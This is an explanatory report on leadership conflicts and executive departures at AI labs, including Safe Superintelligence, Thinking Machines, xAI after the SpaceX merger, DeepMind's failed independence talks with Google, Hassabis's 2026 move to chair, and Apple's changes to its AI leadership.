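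The message gave no reason for Gross's departure. Zeff (2025), in *Ilya Sutskever will lead Safe Superintelligence following his CEO’s exit*, noted that it followed weeks of reports that Mark Zuckerberg was in advanced talks to hire Gross for Meta. Sutskever also acknowledged rumors that other companies wanted to buy the lab, and said he was flattered but intended to keep going. If Gross had wanted to sell and Sutskever had not, they would have disagreed over the lab's direction. But Gross may have left for a better offer, in which case this was not a leadership conflict.

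It is also unclear who held the votes here. Sutskever had a clear advantage because the technical team already reported to him, and he wrote that it would "continue" to do so. The lab could therefore lose its chief executive without much disruption.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after she left OpenAI. In 2025 the lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that October, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*.

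On January 14, 2026, Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, another co-founder and its chief technology officer, and named Soumith Chintala to replace him. OpenAI promptly announced that it had hired Zoph, along with a third co-founder, Luke Metz, and a researcher, Sam Schoenholz. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired them, said the move had been "in the works for several weeks," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

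The two companies' accounts of the dismissal differ. According to Simo's memo to staff, described in WIRED's *Two Thinking Machines Lab Cofounders Are Leaving to Rejoin OpenAI*, Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and she fired him later that week. The technology reporter Kylie Robison wrote that the reason was "unethical conduct." A source close to Thinking Machines told WIRED that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors. WIRED could not verify this with Zoph, who had not responded to its questions, and Murati gave no reason in her public statement. Simo's remark about "several weeks" suggests that the talks with OpenAI began well before Murati dismissed him.

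Murati, the chief executive of Thinking Machines, removed Zoph, its chief technology officer, much as the head of a large company would remove a division head. It is unclear who controls the votes at the company, but this may not have mattered, because a chief technology officer normally answers to the chief executive.

Nevertheless, the dismissal was very public. OpenAI had good reason to publicize hiring a rival's founders, and people close to Thinking Machines had equally good reason to say that the company had fired Zoph rather than lost him. Murati had the authority to dismiss Zoph but could not control what his new employer said. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that a group of key employees had returned to OpenAI within a week. Zoph left OpenAI after five months, according to Field in *Barret Zoph is out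 at OpenAI again after just five months*.

### Where the losing side goes

People who lose these conflicts rarely leave the industry. Musk, the Amodeis, Sutskever and Murati all later founded rivals to OpenAI, and Zoph had a job at OpenAI the same day he lost his post. Mostaque's case is less clear because decentralized AI, the field he left for, could cover many kinds of work.

Few of these disputes reached a vote, partly because the people involved could start or join a rival. A researcher who can raise a billion dollars elsewhere has little reason to spend months trying to win over directors. Someone who is recruiting staff and seeking investors also gains little from a public quarrel with a former employer, at least at first. Musk and Amodei each left OpenAI on outwardly friendly terms and attacked it years later, when they were running competing companies.

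These cases are connected, however. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, so several people appear in more than one dispute. All of the departures also took place while investors and rival labs were competing hard for well-known AI researchers. If money were scarcer, more of the people who lose these disputes might stay and fight.

### xAI before and after SpaceX bought it

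Musk ran xAI first as an independent company and then as part of SpaceX, his rocket company, so we can compare how the same person handled departures under both kinds of ownership. His exact share of the votes at xAI is unclear, but no departure is known to have led to a challenge to his control.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 other people. Four left over the next three years or so, including Kyle Kosic, Igor Babuschkin and Christian Szegedy. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired the lab for shares in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. The other seven co-founders all left within eight weeks. Tony Wu announced his departure on February 10, and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day. The last two had left by March 28, according to The Next Web (2026).

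The farewells were polite. According to Curry (2026) in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, Wu wrote that it was time for his "next chapter," and Ba thanked Musk. The Next Web reported that Ba left amid tensions over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. Ba's responsibilities also included safety, according to Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI*, but the reported tension was about performance.

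Musk played down the departures as part of a planned reorganization, according to Fortune (2026), and said he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up." A late-February organization chart in *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026) showed that two of the co-founders, Guodong Zhang and Toby Pohlen, had taken on bigger roles, but both were gone a month later. Companies don't usually promote people whose exit they are planning, so the plan must have changed quickly. Pohlen left only weeks after Musk put him in charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, and the company reportedly paused the work.

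The merger with SpaceX changed who replaced the people who left xAI. By late February xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, was working under SpaceX's finance chief, and he left in April. By May a SpaceX senior vice president, Michael Nicolls, was running xAI, according to Wayt. Musk also replaced several of the people building xAI's data centers with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. When a leader leaves an independent lab, the lab has to promote from within or recruit, but Musk could now move in managers who had already worked for him, as chief executives of large companies routinely do.

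Reorganizations continued after the founders left. In October Musk said he would rename the division, by then called SpaceXAI, to SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). In November the division laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video generator (The Information, *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*).

The merger may not have caused the wave of departures. Wu and Ba resigned so soon after it that their reasons may have predated it. The deal also turned the co-founders' stakes into shares of a much larger company that was preparing to go public, which may have made it easier for them to leave. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that the exits could complicate the public offering, so Musk and the people leaving both had a financial reason to keep any disagreement private.

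The public learned about as much about conflicts at xAI after SpaceX bought the company as before, and co-founders left with few public complaints in both periods. Musk was in charge throughout, so the merger removed no independent check on him that is known to have worked before. The most direct public accusation came from a former engineer, much less senior than the co-founders, who now runs an AI safety think tank. He sued in June 2026, claiming that xAI had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

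## How did Google settle its early disputes with DeepMind's founders?

xAI kept the same boss when SpaceX bought it, but DeepMind's founders got a new one in 2014, when they sold their London lab to Google. They spent much of the next seven years trying to win back some control over it. Google ended the talks in April 2021 without giving up any, and no board is known to have voted on the question. Along the way one of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman, lost his post at DeepMind after staff complained about how he managed them, and Google gave him a different job.

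The fullest account of both disputes is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about DeepMind and Demis Hassabis, the founder who ran it. The publisher advertises "unprecedented access" to Hassabis, so the book is well informed about the founders' side but may lean toward their view.

### The conditions of the sale

Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in the Economist's magazine *1843*, the lab had plenty of cash and didn't need to sell. The founders were therefore in a good position to set conditions, and they asked for oversight of how Google used their technology and limits on its military use.

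Hodson reported that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. The agreement put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of an Ethics Board. The sale terms also stopped Google from unilaterally taking over the lab's intellectual property. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

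The contract covered only a technology that did not exist. Nothing in Hodson's account suggests that the contract limited Google's ordinary powers as owner over the lab's budget, managers or other projects.

The Ethics Board's membership was also secret. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it, which would have meant they were overseeing their own work. According to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, Suleyman said in 2017 that DeepMind's internal ethics board was concentrating on AGI, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the contract but said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days."

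### Project Mario

A safety board for DeepMind's technology met in August 2015, and according to Mallaby the meeting was a failure. It is unclear whether this was the Ethics Board in the contract. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, attended. That December he helped found OpenAI, and in 2016 he told its leaders by email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress." His example shows that such a board is hard to staff, because people who know enough about AI to oversee a lab often have their own plans for the field and are free to leave and compete.

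The founders then tried to change who controlled DeepMind, in an effort code-named Project Mario. The timing seemed right because Google was reorganizing that year as one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet, and its self-driving car project would soon become a separate company, Waymo. Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind. People familiar with the effort have said that Alphabet executives, including the finance chief, Ruth Porat, opposed him. The executives argued that AI was too strategic to let go and that DeepMind, unlike the car project, had no likely customer except Google.

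One proposal was for a nine-member board with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If all nine voted, Alphabet's directors would have needed at least two independents to reach the majority of five required to dismiss Hassabis, and DeepMind's directors would have needed the same number to overrule Alphabet. Whoever chose the independents would have had great influence over the lab. Like any subsidiary's board, the board would also have needed a contract to stop the parent from replacing its directors.

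Parmy Olson reported a different version in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. She wrote that the founders had suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarizes her report. The two accounts are compatible, since a nonprofit also needs a board and the founders proposed more than one structure over the years.

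A weakness in the founders' case was that independence from Google would have left them with a good deal of power. They would have held a third of the seats on the proposed board, and they reportedly also sat on the Ethics Board.

Suleyman's record with the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work also raises doubts about how much oversight the founders would have accepted. He set up the panel himself, with well-known figures from British health care and technology. Hodson reported that one member, Mike Bracken, asked him to give the panel powers like those of a company's non-executive directors. Suleyman scoffed, according to people familiar with the episode, and Bracken quit in December 2017. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended the arrangement, saying members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality.

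### A plan to walk away

At a 2017 retreat in Scotland, DeepMind's leaders told staff that they planned to break away from Google, according to people who know about the event. Google had not agreed, so the founders needed a way to pressure it.

DeepMind's founders planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors so they could leave if Google refused their terms. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who later sat on OpenAI's board, pledged $1 billion. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, says that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited him together, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let the lab go.

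Advisers doubted that the plan could work. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, so the founders could not take the company with them. They could resign and start again without Google's computers, but they would have to hope that most of the researchers followed. The sale terms may have kept Google from seizing the lab's intellectual property, but nothing in Hodson's description of them suggests that the founders could take it to a new company.

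The money was also less than it seemed. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. At the 2019 rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered about 18 months of losses, and the full $5 billion would have covered seven to eight years. But the losses had grown by more than two-thirds in two years, and they would have been larger still without Google, because all of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies.

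A threat to leave can work even if nobody wants to carry it out, as long as the other side believes it. Hodson thought Hassabis had considerable power because the researchers were loyal to him and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of power in 2023, but they had Microsoft's job offer to fall back on, while DeepMind's researchers would have had to trust a fund that was still $4 billion short.

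In 2018, the founders got a term sheet for $15 billion in funding over ten years, three times what they had hoped to raise elsewhere. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what the lab lost in 2019. It is hard to tell how much Hoffman's pledge contributed to the offer, because Google also had good reasons to keep Hassabis happy while he was producing results like AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

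### How the talks ended

A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal but usually doesn't oblige either side to complete it. Lawyers still had to turn this one into contracts, and the two sides redrafted for years without reaching a final agreement.

The delay suited Google because it already owned DeepMind and would keep control unless it signed an agreement with the founders. Giving up control of such a valuable subsidiary would probably also have required approval from Alphabet's board, whereas Google could refuse without it.

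While the founders were negotiating for independence, Google could still use its ordinary powers as owner. In November 2018 it announced a new division, Google Health, and five days later news came that DeepMind's health team would join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman, who led the team, had promised in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services." DeepMind told Hodson that "we all agreed" on the move and that no contract would transfer without the hospitals' consent. Hodson reported that the move angered employees of the health team. It also showed staff how easily Google could take over part of the lab.

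A source close to DeepMind also told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the founders' earn-outs by two years. An earn-out is part of the sale price that founders receive later, often only if they stay. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. He was unlikely to stay for the money alone, but the delay would have made resigning during the talks more expensive for any of the founders.

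The people in the negotiation changed too. Hodson called Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive at the time, a "sympathiser" of DeepMind and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, replaced him. Pichai had described AI as key to the company's future, so he had a strong reason to keep DeepMind. Page and Sergey Brin still had enough votes to intervene for the lab, but neither is known to have done so. Suleyman, who had helped recruit Hoffman, left DeepMind in the same period.

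In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that negotiations for a more autonomous structure were over, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), another summary of the Journal's report. He also said that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work. Olson identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. The founders had asked instead for oversight that Google did not control.

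Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit-like structure made no sense given how much Google had invested, according to techyes. That was a reasonable position for an owner, since few companies would continue to fund a lab they could no longer direct, and Alphabet's directors have duties to shareholders, who might well have objected. But the term sheet suggests that at least some people at Alphabet had been willing to consider such a structure three years earlier. By 2021 the lab's losses had grown and AI mattered more to Google's business, so Google would have given up more by granting independence than it would have in 2018.

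A DeepMind spokesperson said publicly that "of course we've discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group," and that the lab still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support." The statement confirms the central point of the Journal's report, that there were talks about the lab's structure, but it doesn't mention a refusal or any of the terms that Mallaby later described. The phrase "within the Alphabet group" also plays down the founders' ambitions, because the $5 billion plan was to leave the group altogether.

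It is unclear what became of the 2014 contract. If it applied only to AGI, Google could put its own executives in charge of reviewing DeepMind's current work without breaking the contract. As techyes pointed out, the Journal's report did not mention the status of the original Ethics Board.

Hassabis did not resign. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put him in charge of the combined division. He has since come to think that personal influence works better than formal structures. He remained chief executive until August 2026, when he became the division's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

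### Suleyman's move to Google

Suleyman led DeepMind's ethics work and its applied division, which looked for practical uses for the lab's research. He lost day-to-day control of the health unit in late 2018. He was removed from his other roles the next year, after staff complained about his management.

Some of those complaints went to a member of the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, according to an unnamed source in a CNBC report that The Standard reprinted. Insider later reported that employees had complained of bullying for years, and that at least two cases ended in confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* summarizes Insider's findings. Confidential settlements can keep complaints from colleagues and the public, which may help explain why so little came out earlier.

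An outside lawyer then investigated and wrote a report of about 25 pages, according to Mallaby. Google and DeepMind later confirmed that they had used an external lawyer but declined to say what the lawyer concluded. A DeepMind spokesperson said it would not be appropriate to comment on confidential employee processes. OpenAI, by contrast, published a summary of WilmerHale's findings about Altman.

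Suleyman says the company gave him a choice about what happened next. Business Insider reported that DeepMind also called his leave a mutual decision. He probably had some say over the terms, but his employer could take away his team whether or not he agreed, so his consent is weak evidence that he wanted to go.

Suleyman went on leave in July 2019, and the announcement called it a "sabbatical." The press reported it on August 21. Turner and Bergen (2019) wrote in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that the leave followed controversy over some of the projects he had led, and they recalled the criticism of DeepMind's use of British patient records. A DeepMind spokeswoman said he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years" and gave no other reason. On August 22, Suleyman tweeted that he was taking "personal time for a break to recharge."

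The leak therefore revealed Suleyman's leave but not the reason for it. Anyone following the story that week would have thought he was either tired or in trouble over the health projects. DeepMind's statement may have been literally true, since he was taking time out, but it did not mention the complaints or the investigation.

In December Suleyman announced on Twitter that he would join Google in January. Shead (2019), in *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding*, noted that he did not say what the job was. He became a vice president working on AI policy. Tech Brew called the job a promotion and reported that there were two layers of management between him and Pichai.

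Suleyman's job at Google carried the title of vice president, but Google and DeepMind described it as an "individual contributor role" and said he was "not managing large teams." A vice president in a large company usually has many people under them. Google could take away his power over staff and still give him a senior title, because the two don't have to go together in a company of that size. A small independent lab has few senior jobs without a team, so this would have been much harder to arrange there.

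The companies confirmed the complaints in January 2021, after the Journal reported them. In a joint statement, they said that Suleyman had undertaken "professional development training to address areas of concern" and that the training was continuing. Suleyman told the Journal that he had "accepted feedback" that he "drove people too hard" and that his management style was at times "not constructive." He apologized "unequivocally to those who were affected."

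The companies and Suleyman gave similar accounts. Both said there were legitimate concerns about how he managed people, and neither said he was forced out. The companies put more weight on the remedy, and Suleyman on having accepted the criticism. Insider's sources described worse behavior than either acknowledged. The lawyer's report, which might settle the matter, remains private.

Suleyman's absence may have helped Google in the negotiations without being part of a plan. DeepMind's own staff had complained about him, he accepted at least some of the complaints, and any employer would have had to act on them, whatever it thought about independence. The timing might still suggest that Google removed him to weaken the founders' campaign, because he was one of the two founders who had recruited Hoffman and he left while the talks were still going on.

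Keeping Suleyman on the payroll probably helped keep the dispute quiet. He moved between two parts of Alphabet, so he had no new employer with a reason to contradict the official account, as OpenAI did when it hired Barret Zoph. He would also have risked his new job by attacking that account himself. The settlements and the strict non-disclosure agreements that Hodson found among DeepMind's researchers would have discouraged others from talking.

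Tech Brew contrasted Google's patience toward Suleyman with how quickly it fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team and published research critical of the large language models the company was building. Their exits immediately became public fights. Google could transfer Suleyman discreetly because DeepMind was part of a large company, but it still had to choose to offer him the move.

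At Google, Suleyman also got a seat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, the committee that would review DeepMind's work. He was a member when the talks over DeepMind's independence ended. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was due to join him, according to Fudzilla. He later left Google to become a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, as Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* reported. Hoffman was already a partner there.

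## Why did Google DeepMind lose its chief executive in August 2026?

Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind for another five years after the talks over its independence failed. On August 5, 2026, he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over the lab, but Google did not name a new chief executive.

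### What changed on August 5

Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, each explained the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence felt "close at hand" and that he had decided to hand over his daily duties so he could "focus on the big picture." Pichai wrote that the two of them had "been long discussing" such a role. Hassabis would also keep running Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

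Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, oversees Google's Gemini models, its most advanced AI research and the Gemini app. A Google spokesperson said he would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions (Cai, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Hassabis will have few people reporting to him, an Alphabet spokesperson told Cai (*Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*).

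Hassabis probably has less power as chair than the title suggests. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* reports that DeepMind had not previously had a chair separate from its executives. Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, not to Hassabis. Hassabis no longer makes the decisions, but he can advise both men, and they may well listen to a Nobel laureate.

Dropping the title of chief executive made little legal difference. Some employees nevertheless saw it as a further loss of influence for a once-independent lab, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quoted an engineer at the lab who called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend."

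### How control of Gemini moved away from Hassabis

Hassabis gained power at first. In 2023, after ChatGPT surprised Google, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's American AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, and Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Brain, became its chief scientist. Pichai expected the merger to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI," according to *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. The merger also made DeepMind much harder to separate from Google, because the lab was now building the models that Google's products needed.

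In 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams into the lab to be closer to the people building the models, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Gemini had recently generated historically inaccurate pictures of people, which embarrassed the company. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* that Hassabis demanded more control after that episode and got it.

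By then, however, he was leaving much of the work on Gemini to others. Two of Cai's sources said he handed management of the model to his deputies soon after he got the project started in 2023.

In June 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional post of chief AI architect for Google, to get Gemini into Google's products faster. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that he would move from London to California and report directly to Pichai in the new job, while still reporting to Hassabis in the old one. Hassabis kept his title and teams, but his deputy could now take matters to Pichai without going through him.

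Four of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu then became the central figure in shaping Gemini, while some other DeepMind leaders lost influence. Five said that by August 2026 he had overseen the development of the models for more than a year. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. That claim has a single anonymous source, but Kavukcuoglu's promotion is consistent with it. It is unclear whether Hassabis was giving responsibilities away or Google was taking them, since the organization chart would look much the same either way.

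As chief executive, Hassabis could overrule his chief technology officer, at least on paper, and he lost that power when he gave up the job. Martin Peers of The Information thought the August announcement "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab from day to day. Peers was right about the daily work but understated what Hassabis gave up.

### Did Hassabis want to go?

The best evidence that Hassabis chose to leave is Albergotti's (2026) *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that the move was at least a year in the making and that nobody had pushed him out. He found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and cared more about using AI to cure diseases and preventing it from accidentally causing a catastrophe. Albergotti interviewed him in June and found him uninterested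 in discussing Google's AI products.

Some of Hassabis's staff had noticed his absence too. One engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the office where people worked on Gemini. A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

A friend of Hassabis told the Financial Times that he was relieved and excited, according to 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. The friend said that Hassabis would keep considerable influence, have more time for Isomorphic and not have to move to the United States. People who know what Hassabis is thinking are likely to be on good terms with him and to prefer a story in which he made the decision. Not having to move is a slightly odd reason for relief, unless Google had wanted the head of DeepMind to work in California. If it had, Hassabis may have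 left willingly, but only after Google had made the job less attractive to him.

### Late models and weak coding

Google was also having trouble with its models. In April Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told hundreds of employees that DeepMind needed to move faster. In May Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased when Hassabis stepped down. Albergotti estimated that Google's models were about six months behind the best at coding, and several DeepMind engineers said this was because the company hadn't made coding a priority.

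Google did not attribute the leadership change to the delays, according to Axios, though a spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to get better at coding.

Kavukcuoglu oversaw Gemini, so punishing Hassabis for the delays would have made little sense. One engineer traced many of the mistakes to the summer of 2025, around when Kavukcuoglu was promoted. If Google had wanted to hold someone responsible, it would hardly have put Kavukcuoglu in charge of the whole lab.

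The delays make more sense as a reason to simplify the chain of command. Two people told Cai that limited computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left work on coding short of resources. Putting Kavukcuoglu in sole charge gave the lab one person who could settle such disagreements. Another engineer told Nolan that when something at Google does badly, the usual response is "a huge reorg."

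### Did Google want tighter control?

The Financial Times spoke to a dozen people familiar with Google and concluded that the company was moving control of its AI work from London to California, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026), a longer Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, adds that the reorganization had been planned for months. Several people said Google's leaders were frustrated that Hassabis paid too little attention to its business needs. One source of friction was his decision to give away AlphaFold, the protein-structure prediction program that won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold was a large project that had earned Google little money.

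According to 鲍 in *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, a person close to Google disputed that there was tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led the first release of Gemini. Reuters reported in 2025 that Hassabis had worked against some efforts that could have brought in revenue, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

Google's cloud division, which sells access to AI models, was pleased with the change. Kavukcuoglu had been its main contact at DeepMind even before he moved to California, and its leaders hoped he would ease their disputes with the lab over scarce AI chips, according to Cai.

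Brin and Larry Page could have used their votes to back Hassabis against Pichai, but an appeal to Brin would probably have gone badly. Brin, who has no executive title, was pushing Google to put more resources into Gemini. He worked at the desk next to Kavukcuoglu's, and one of Cai's sources said he backed Kavukcuoglu.

On August 6, at a lab-wide meeting, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams were moving from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Two people who knew about the meeting told Cai about the transfers. Their account is stronger evidence of tighter control than any account of what Google's leaders felt, because it describes something Google was doing. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes.

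A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to California, that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would remain in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But the man with the final say works in California, even if most of the leaders stay in London.

### Jeff Dean's exit

Dean left Google after 27 years, on the same day as the announcement about Hassabis. He founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is a founding investor and will supply the startup with computing power, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

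Pichai's message named only one colleague leaving with Dean, the veteran engineer Sanjay Ghemawat. Discovery Loop's website listed two more founders, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, as The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* pointed out. The omission made the news look better than it was, because Vinyals had been leading the technical work on Gemini with Dean. Their third co-lead, Noam Shazeer, had left for OpenAI in June.

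Google told Axios that Dean's exit and Hassabis's change of role were not connected. The two men may have made their decisions independently. Axios reported that Dean told The New York Times his team could make choices outside Google that were "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests." He also thanked his former colleagues in a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Google invested in his startup, which it probably would not have done if they had parted on bad terms.

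The timing is harder to explain as coincidence. Google had to agree on its investment in Discovery Loop, so it presumably knew about Dean's plans before it announced Hassabis's new role. Alphabet did not explain why both changes came on the same day. The two men may also have left their posts for similar reasons, since each wanted to work on science that did not have to serve Google's products.

Alphabet's shares fell about 4% that day, a loss of roughly $180 billion for a company worth around $4.4 trillion. Investors learned of both changes at almost the same time, so we can't tell from the fall which one worried them more.

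### Was this a conflict at all?

Two more dramatic explanations have circulated, neither backed by firm evidence. The website Pathfounders, citing industry sources, claimed that Hassabis had planned to leave Google at the same time as Dean. Google's management supposedly feared that losing both would crash the share price, and persuaded him to become chair and leave quietly later. 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026) relayed the claim, along with Pathfounders' prediction that he would be gone within a year, by August 2027. In a Bloomberg column, Parmy Olson, who had reported on DeepMind's failed independence talks, suspected a falling-out, which Constantin called informed speculation.

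The better-sourced reports describe a disagreement over the lab's direction, not over who should run it. There is no known evidence that Hassabis tried to keep his post or that Pichai threatened to remove him. This is a weak example of a leadership conflict compared with OpenAI in 2023.

This is still probably a conflict in the sense used here, because the disagreement seems to have helped end Hassabis's time in charge. He disliked being a product executive, and Google increasingly needed one. Reports that he wanted to leave are therefore easy to reconcile with reports that Google's leaders were frustrated with him. Both sides could prefer the new arrangement, even if the dispute over commercial work had made the old one unpleasant.

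Google found Hassabis another senior job, as it had for Suleyman. He also kept his drug discovery company and a say in strategy. He had little reason to complain in public, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether he had asked for the new role or reluctantly accepted it.

### What has happened since

Google released four versions of Gemini 4, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between October 13 and November 18, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). The models put Google back in competition with Anthropic at the top of industry benchmarks. Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, was a major factor in this progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

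Gemini 4 was already well under way in August, when Hassabis praised its progress in his message to staff, and Kavukcuoglu was in charge of the models both before and after the reorganization. Clearer authority may have helped him work faster, but the releases alone are not enough evidence to credit the reorganization.

Hassabis was still chair in late November. Kavukcuoglu said the two worked together very closely but acknowledged that Hassabis's attention had moved from large language models to other areas, according to 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026). That shift fits what Hassabis said he wanted, but it also suggests he has less to do with Google's most powerful models than his title implies.

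The lab had been losing well-known researchers before the change. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, joined Anthropic in June, as did two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. 凤凰网科技 reported that, after the announcement, a former DeepMind executive working for a competitor told the Financial Times that several employees had been in touch about leaving. It is unclear how many left, and departures would be hard to attribute to the change because some researchers were leaving for labs about to go public, and others over burnout or Google's contract with the Pentagon.

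It is also unclear whether Google has kept its promise of research autonomy. A spokesperson made the promise without publicly specifying a budget, a share of computing power or any decisions the lab could make without Pichai's consent. Some of the leaders who left in August had given their staff unusual freedom to work on projects unrelated to Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams, according to Cai. What happens to them would be a better test of the promise than the success of Gemini 4, because Google would want Gemini 4 to succeed whether or not the lab was free to pursue other work.

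## How have Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple replaced their AI chiefs?

Google kept Demis Hassabis and gave him a new title. Since 2025, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have replaced senior AI executives or reduced their responsibilities. None of the four is known to have put these decisions to a board vote.

Apple's change of AI chief closely follows a sequence that the changes at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon resemble only at first sight. In this sequence, the chief executive brings in a new manager above or beside the AI chief and moves some of the AI chief's work elsewhere. The AI chief then takes an advisory title or leaves, and the company thanks them in its announcement without mentioning a dispute.

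### Apple

John Giannandrea left Google for Apple in 2018 and ran its AI work, including the voice assistant Siri. He reported to Tim Cook, the chief executive. On March 7, 2025, Apple admitted that a more personal version of Siri, which it had already advertised, would take longer than planned. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products. Cook gave Siri to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset and would report to Craig Federighi, the head of software. In April Bloomberg reported that Apple was also taking the robotics team from Giannandrea and moving it to the hardware division.

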